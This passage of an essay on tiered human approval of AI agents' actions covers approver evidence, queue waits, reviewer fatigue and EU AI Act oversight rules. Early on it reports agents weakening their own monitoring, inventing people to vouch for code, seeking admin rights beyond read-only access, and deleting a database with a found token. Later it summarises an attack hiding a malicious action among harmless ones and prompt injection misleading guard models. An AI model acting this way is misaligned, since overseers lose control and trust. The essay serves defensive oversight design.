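If the company has a good reason to take one of these actions, a person does it from their own account. Nobody is then tempted to click "approve" on a persuasive request, which matters because the testers approved most of the commands that Anthropic's check blocked. Agents have also attempted several of the listed actions. OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring, and the agent in AISI's test invented people to vouch for its code. At Anthropic, an agent that was supposed to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control.

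Telling the agent not to do these things isn't enough. Besanson treats written instructions to the model as the weakest way to enforce a rule, and controls outside the agent as the strongest. The PocketOS agent could delete the database because it found a token that allowed the deletion, and denying an agent access to such tokens prevents it from misusing them.

### What the approvers see

For a request to delete a storage volume, the company's own software would show the approvers what the volume contains, which programs have used it in the past week, and when somebody last restored its backup successfully. They would also see the exact command, its expected effect in plain language, the steps for undoing it, and the user's original request. The agent would write only the command.

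If the user's words are ambiguous, the approver should ask the user instead of guessing, since Anthropic's check most often went wrong over consent.

Approvers record a provisional decision before opening the agent's explanation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the same order, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that human oversight is meaningful only if the person can see independently what the agent is doing. Approvers can change their decision after reading the explanation, since it may contain something missing from the evidence. The company keeps both decisions, which shows how often the agent's explanation changes approvers' minds.

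Where possible, approvers judge a whole plan before the agent starts, since Claude Code's users reject far more plans than single commands. The plan names the systems and records that the agent may change. Steps within the plan then need only the automated check, and any other step counts as a new request. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a control that carries out only the exact action a person approved. Circumstances can change after approval, so the software should recheck the evidence just before an irreversible step. The approval lapses if a program has started using the volume in the meantime.

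### A fleet that proposes 2,000 actions a day

Suppose a company's agents propose 2,000 actions a day, and four senior people can each spend 90 minutes reviewing them. If they split all 2,000, each action gets 10.8 seconds, about half the time the Israeli officer reported spending on each target. If only 24 actions reach them, each action gets 15 minutes.

The actions might divide as follows. The numbers are invented, and a real company would have to count its own.

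| Tier | Actions a day | Human review | Time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 1,500 | None | None |
| Automated check | 440 | 5% sample, 5 minutes each | About 2 hours |
| Trained approver | 48 | 10 minutes each | 8 hours |
| Two approvers | 12 | 10 minutes from a trained approver, 15 from a senior one | 5 hours |

People approve 60 actions a day beforehand, or 3% of the total, and review a sample of another 22 afterwards. If 1% of the actions that pass the automated check are harmful, the sample will contain one about every four or five days. That is too few to prevent much harm directly, but the sample should reveal a serious rise in the harmful share. At 5%, it would contain about one harmful action a day.

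The table sends 12 requests a day to senior approvers, although they have time for 24. The spare time keeps the queue short.

### How long requests wait

Suppose the four senior people take turns, so that one of them is on duty at any moment for six hours a day. Requests arrive at random during those hours, and reviews average 15 minutes, though some take much longer than others. Besanson applies a standard queueing formula to this kind of problem. For one approver, it gives

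average wait = average review time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the approver is busy.

| Requests in six hours | Share of time busy | Average wait before the review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 50% | 15 minutes |
| 18 | 75% | 45 minutes |
| About 22 | 90% | 135 minutes |
| 24 | 100% | Keeps growing |

The average wait becomes nine times as long even though the number of requests less than doubles. A queue forms whenever several requests arrive together, and an approver who is busy 90% of the time has few free minutes to clear it. At 24 requests a day, the approver has no spare time. These waits count only the hours when somebody is on duty, so a request sent at midnight also waits until morning.

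If two approvers are on duty together and each is busy 90% of the time, sharing one queue cuts the average wait from 135 to 64 minutes, because each request goes to whoever is free first. The company should therefore avoid assigning each agent to its own senior approver.

The average wait for approval can grow even when the average review gets shorter. *Queue & AI* (2026) models teams whose AI tools reduce the average human time per task but occasionally cause long corrections. Suppose a tool that summarises evidence cuts 95% of reviews to six minutes, but misleads the approver in the other 5%, which then take two hours. With 12 requests a day, the average review falls from 15 minutes to just under 12, but the average wait rises from 15 minutes to about 21 because requests queue behind the two-hour reviews.

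### Limits, deadlines and emergencies

Each tier needs a daily limit on requests. When requests exceed it, Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing seems better, since a second approver would add work when approvers are already short of time. Each agent also needs its own smaller limit, or one malfunctioning agent could use up all 12 requests allowed that day.

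A request that gets no answer by its deadline stays blocked. Otherwise dangerous actions would go through without review on the busiest days, when approvers are least able to look at them. In one of Besanson's examples, an agent's purchase order of €50,000 or more fails unless a manager approves it within 10 minutes. A manager who needed 15 minutes to review the order would miss that deadline even with no other requests waiting, so the deadline has to allow for the length of a review. With a deadline of two hours of the approver's time on duty, about 2% of requests would expire at 12 requests a day, and roughly 45% at 22 a day. The second figure would be somewhat lower in practice because expired requests leave the queue.

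Every approver has a named deputy with the same training and access, so that staff aren't tempted to bypass approval when the approver is on holiday. If neither is available, the action stays blocked unless it qualifies as an emergency.

In an emergency, such as an outage that stops customers from paying, one trained approver can release a repair alone. The software still logs everything and, if there is time, copies the data before the repair. A senior person who had no part in the decision reviews it the next day. Hospitals that allow urgent antibiotics before approval similarly avoid delay by reviewing the decision later. Even in an emergency, the approver can't release anything on the prohibited list.

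The company should count how often staff use this route and look into any increase, since they may be using it to avoid ordinary review. Some software teams may do the same with emergency changes.

### Where senior review stops paying

The value formula from the opening example shows which actions belong in the top tier. All its inputs are assumptions, and the senior approver is the only check.

| Assumed input | Restarting a test server | Permanently deleting customer records |
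|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of proposals (p) | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate (c) | 60% | 60% |
| Harm avoided per catch (H) | $500 | $200,000 |
| Share of sound proposals refused (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Benefit lost per wrong refusal (B) | $20 | $400 |
| Cost of delay (D) | $10 | $100 |
| Cost of the reviewer's time (R) | $50 | $50 |
| Value of senior review per request | $58 loss | $1,030 gain |

The $1,030 figure overstates the value of a senior approver in the top tier, because an automated check and a trained approver also examine the request. The senior approver adds value only by stopping harmful proposals that both would have passed. If such proposals make up 10% of all harmful ones, senior review prevents $200 of harm per request and costs about $170 in time, delay and wrong refusals, so the net gain falls to about $30.

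Dividing the $170 by the extra harmful proposals caught gives the smallest loss at which senior review pays for itself.

| Extra share of harmful proposals that the senior approver stops | Smallest loss that justifies the review |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | $85,000 |
| 10 percentage points | $170,000 |
| 5 percentage points | $340,000 |
| 1 percentage point | $1.7 million |

Anthropic's testers stopped only 0.6 percentage points more of the dangerous commands than the automated check alone. At that rate, the loss would have to be about $3 million to justify the review. A senior approver with good evidence and 15 minutes should do much better than a tester clicking through prompts, but a company can't know that without measuring it.

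The share of requests that are harmful matters as much as the catch rate. If one request in 1,000 is harmful instead of one in 100, every figure in the second table becomes ten times larger. Better agents and better automated checks therefore reduce the number of actions that justify senior review. A company that accepts these assumptions and expects senior review to raise the catch rate by ten points would reserve the top tier for actions that could lose more than $170,000. If more than 12 requests a day still met that threshold, the company would have to raise it or find more senior time.

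### Testing the approvers

The company can measure the extra share in that table by planting harmful requests in the top tier and making sure that approving them has no effect. Four a week would give about 200 a year. Because the two approvers answer separately, each planted request shows whether the senior approver caught something that the trained one missed. If this happens 20 times in 200, the true share is probably between 7% and 15%. That is precise enough to show whether the senior approver is worth keeping for the largest losses, but not to set the exact threshold.

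Four planted requests among 60 ordinary ones in a five-day week may also keep approvers unusually alert. Planting fewer would be more realistic but take longer.

Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying real past decisions. Reviewers with plenty of time work out the right answer, and the company compares it with what people decide under a normal workload. Some of the replayed requests should be sound, since an approver who refuses everything would catch every bad one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds a simple measure, how often people approve a request without opening the evidence.

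### What research on reviewer capacity adds

Much of the 2026 research on approving agents' actions treats human attention as a limited resource. Reid and colleagues recommend capping the load for each reviewer, tier and period, and tracking how long requests wait and how quickly people answer them. The daily limits above apply the same idea.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates what happens without such limits. An automated guard scores each of 125 actions and sends the riskier ones to a reviewer. The reviewer makes no mistakes for a set number of decisions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further decision, down to a minimum reliability of 20%. When the reviewer could handle 25 actions before tiring, sending them every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of the actions gave the best result, letting 42% of the dangerous ones through. For a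 reviewer who could handle 50 actions, sending 72% worked best.

The author chose hard cases. About two-thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous, whereas most of what an agent does in a day is harmless, so the result doesn't mean that a company should send two-thirds of its agents' actions to a person. The author also acknowledges that the result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. It shows that extra review can do harm if people tire in this way, but only a study of real reviewers could show how quickly they tire.

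The same simulation includes an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack didn't begin to work until there were about 100 harmless actions. A sudden surge in requests should therefore pause the agent, even if each request looks harmless.

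The choice of agent also affects the reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. On 2,000 tasks a day, that is 784 reviews compared with 592. The system that needed less review may have been better at signalling which answers were likely to be wrong. A company choosing between agents should compare how much review they need as well as how often they succeed.

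### Tiers in current products

Products already contain several parts of this design. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in use in April 2026. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can access, 15 ask for approval while it works, and 14 let users write rules. Huang and Zhou describe a common way of combining these controls, in which the system first blocks whatever a rule forbids, then allows whatever a rule permits, and asks a person about the rest.

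Wang and colleagues found no system that relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe, and took this as evidence that human participation is indispensable. That evidence is weaker now, because since August auto mode has become the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In auto mode, people still set the rules and take over after repeated blocks, but a model makes most of the individual decisions they used to make.

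Claude Code's tiers resemble the lower half of the design. Companies can add to the list of actions that the check will never approve. If the check repeatedly blocks the agent and no person is available to take over, Claude Code ends the session, which is similar to letting a request expire.

The main difference is that in Claude Code the user takes over, and the user may know nothing about the database at risk and may want the task finished. A company that wants a trained or senior approver for the most dangerous actions has to add that step itself, for example by configuring the database to block any deletion without two recorded approvals.

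Agents in current products also tend to accumulate permissions. Wang and colleagues point out that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent can do, and that no system has a principled way to narrow it again. A simple remedy would be to make these permissions expire after 30 days, so that users renew only the ones still in use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight for "high-risk" systems, a category that depends mainly on what a system is for. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among those included. An agent that repairs booking software would usually fall outside the category.

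*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. *Article 26*, also published by the Commission, requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and suspend use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

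Neither article requires overseers to be senior. "Authority" plausibly means the power to overrule or stop the system, which a company can give to a trained engineer. A head of department who lacks the training or time to use that power would be a poor fit for the rule. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often treat an organisational chart as sufficient proof of human oversight.

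Article 14 contains a requirement that closely resembles the top tier's two separate decisions. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law. These are some of the uses where a mistaken identification could do the most harm.

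None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law firm Garrigues says they will now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as education and employment, and on August 2, 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products. So there is no evidence yet on whether the rules improve oversight.

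### Does the automated check become the real decision-maker?

In the example fleet, software alone decides 1,940 of the 2,000 actions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, people keep formal authority over those actions, while much of the real authority passes to the software check. Having people approve all 2,000 wouldn't restore their real authority, because with 10.8 seconds for each action, they would mostly accept what the agent proposed.

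The more serious worry is that the check and the agent could fail together. Wang and colleagues argue that the hidden instructions that mislead an agent may also mislead a model guarding it. Reid and colleagues warn that models used as judges can make the same errors as the systems they judge. Besanson would use fixed rules about facts, such as the size of a payment, instead of a second model. But fixed rules can't determine whether a user who asked an agent to "clean up" wanted it to delete old work.

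The design therefore uses fixed rules to assign each action to a tier and a model to assess actions within that tier. The model can block an action or send it to a person, but it can't move an action to a lower tier. If hidden instructions cause the model to classify deleting every customer record as harmless, two people must still approve the deletion. An error in the rules would be more dangerous because it could send a whole class of harmful actions to the wrong tier, so changes to the rules should go through the top tier.

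People may also lose the skills they need to overrule the software. Reid and colleagues suggest keeping some decisions for people so that they stay in practice, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that putting someone's name in an escalation table doesn't preserve their skill. Trained approvers could restore a database themselves every few months. This takes time, but an approver who can no longer restore one is unlikely to notice that a backup is unusable.

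### Are senior people needed for accountability even if they catch little?

A customer whose records have disappeared will want a person to be held accountable, and an AI agent can't be. A company could reasonably pay for a senior approver's signature for that reason alone. In the example, a senior approver who never refused a request would cost $150 per request in time and delay, or $1,800 a day for 12 requests. That cost may be acceptable if a contract or a regulator requires the signature.

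A signature makes someone usefully accountable only if they could have decided differently. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a system that records each approval against a named person, so that the company can trace a careless one. The paper acknowledges that the system cannot control how well that person evaluates the request. The officials who signed the Carter Page applications were also identifiable, but that did not supply the facts missing from the applications. A head of engineering who receives 2,000 requests a day cannot evaluate each one carefully, so blaming them for the one that goes wrong mostly gives the company someone to punish.

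Senior people can instead be held responsible for things they have time to control. One named executive could be responsible for the rules that assign tiers, the daily limits, the use of the emergency route and the approvers' measured catch rate. If the catch rate fell to 20% and the executive did nothing for three months, the company could hold them accountable for a clear failure. At the Chinese bank, ratings improved after the officers who produced them became personally liable, which suggests that responsibility works best when it falls on someone who can improve the result.

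This arrangement would also cover the 1,988 actions a day that no senior approver sees. Those actions may cause most of the harm an agent fleet does, and if senior approvers sign off only on the other 12, nobody senior is responsible for that harm.
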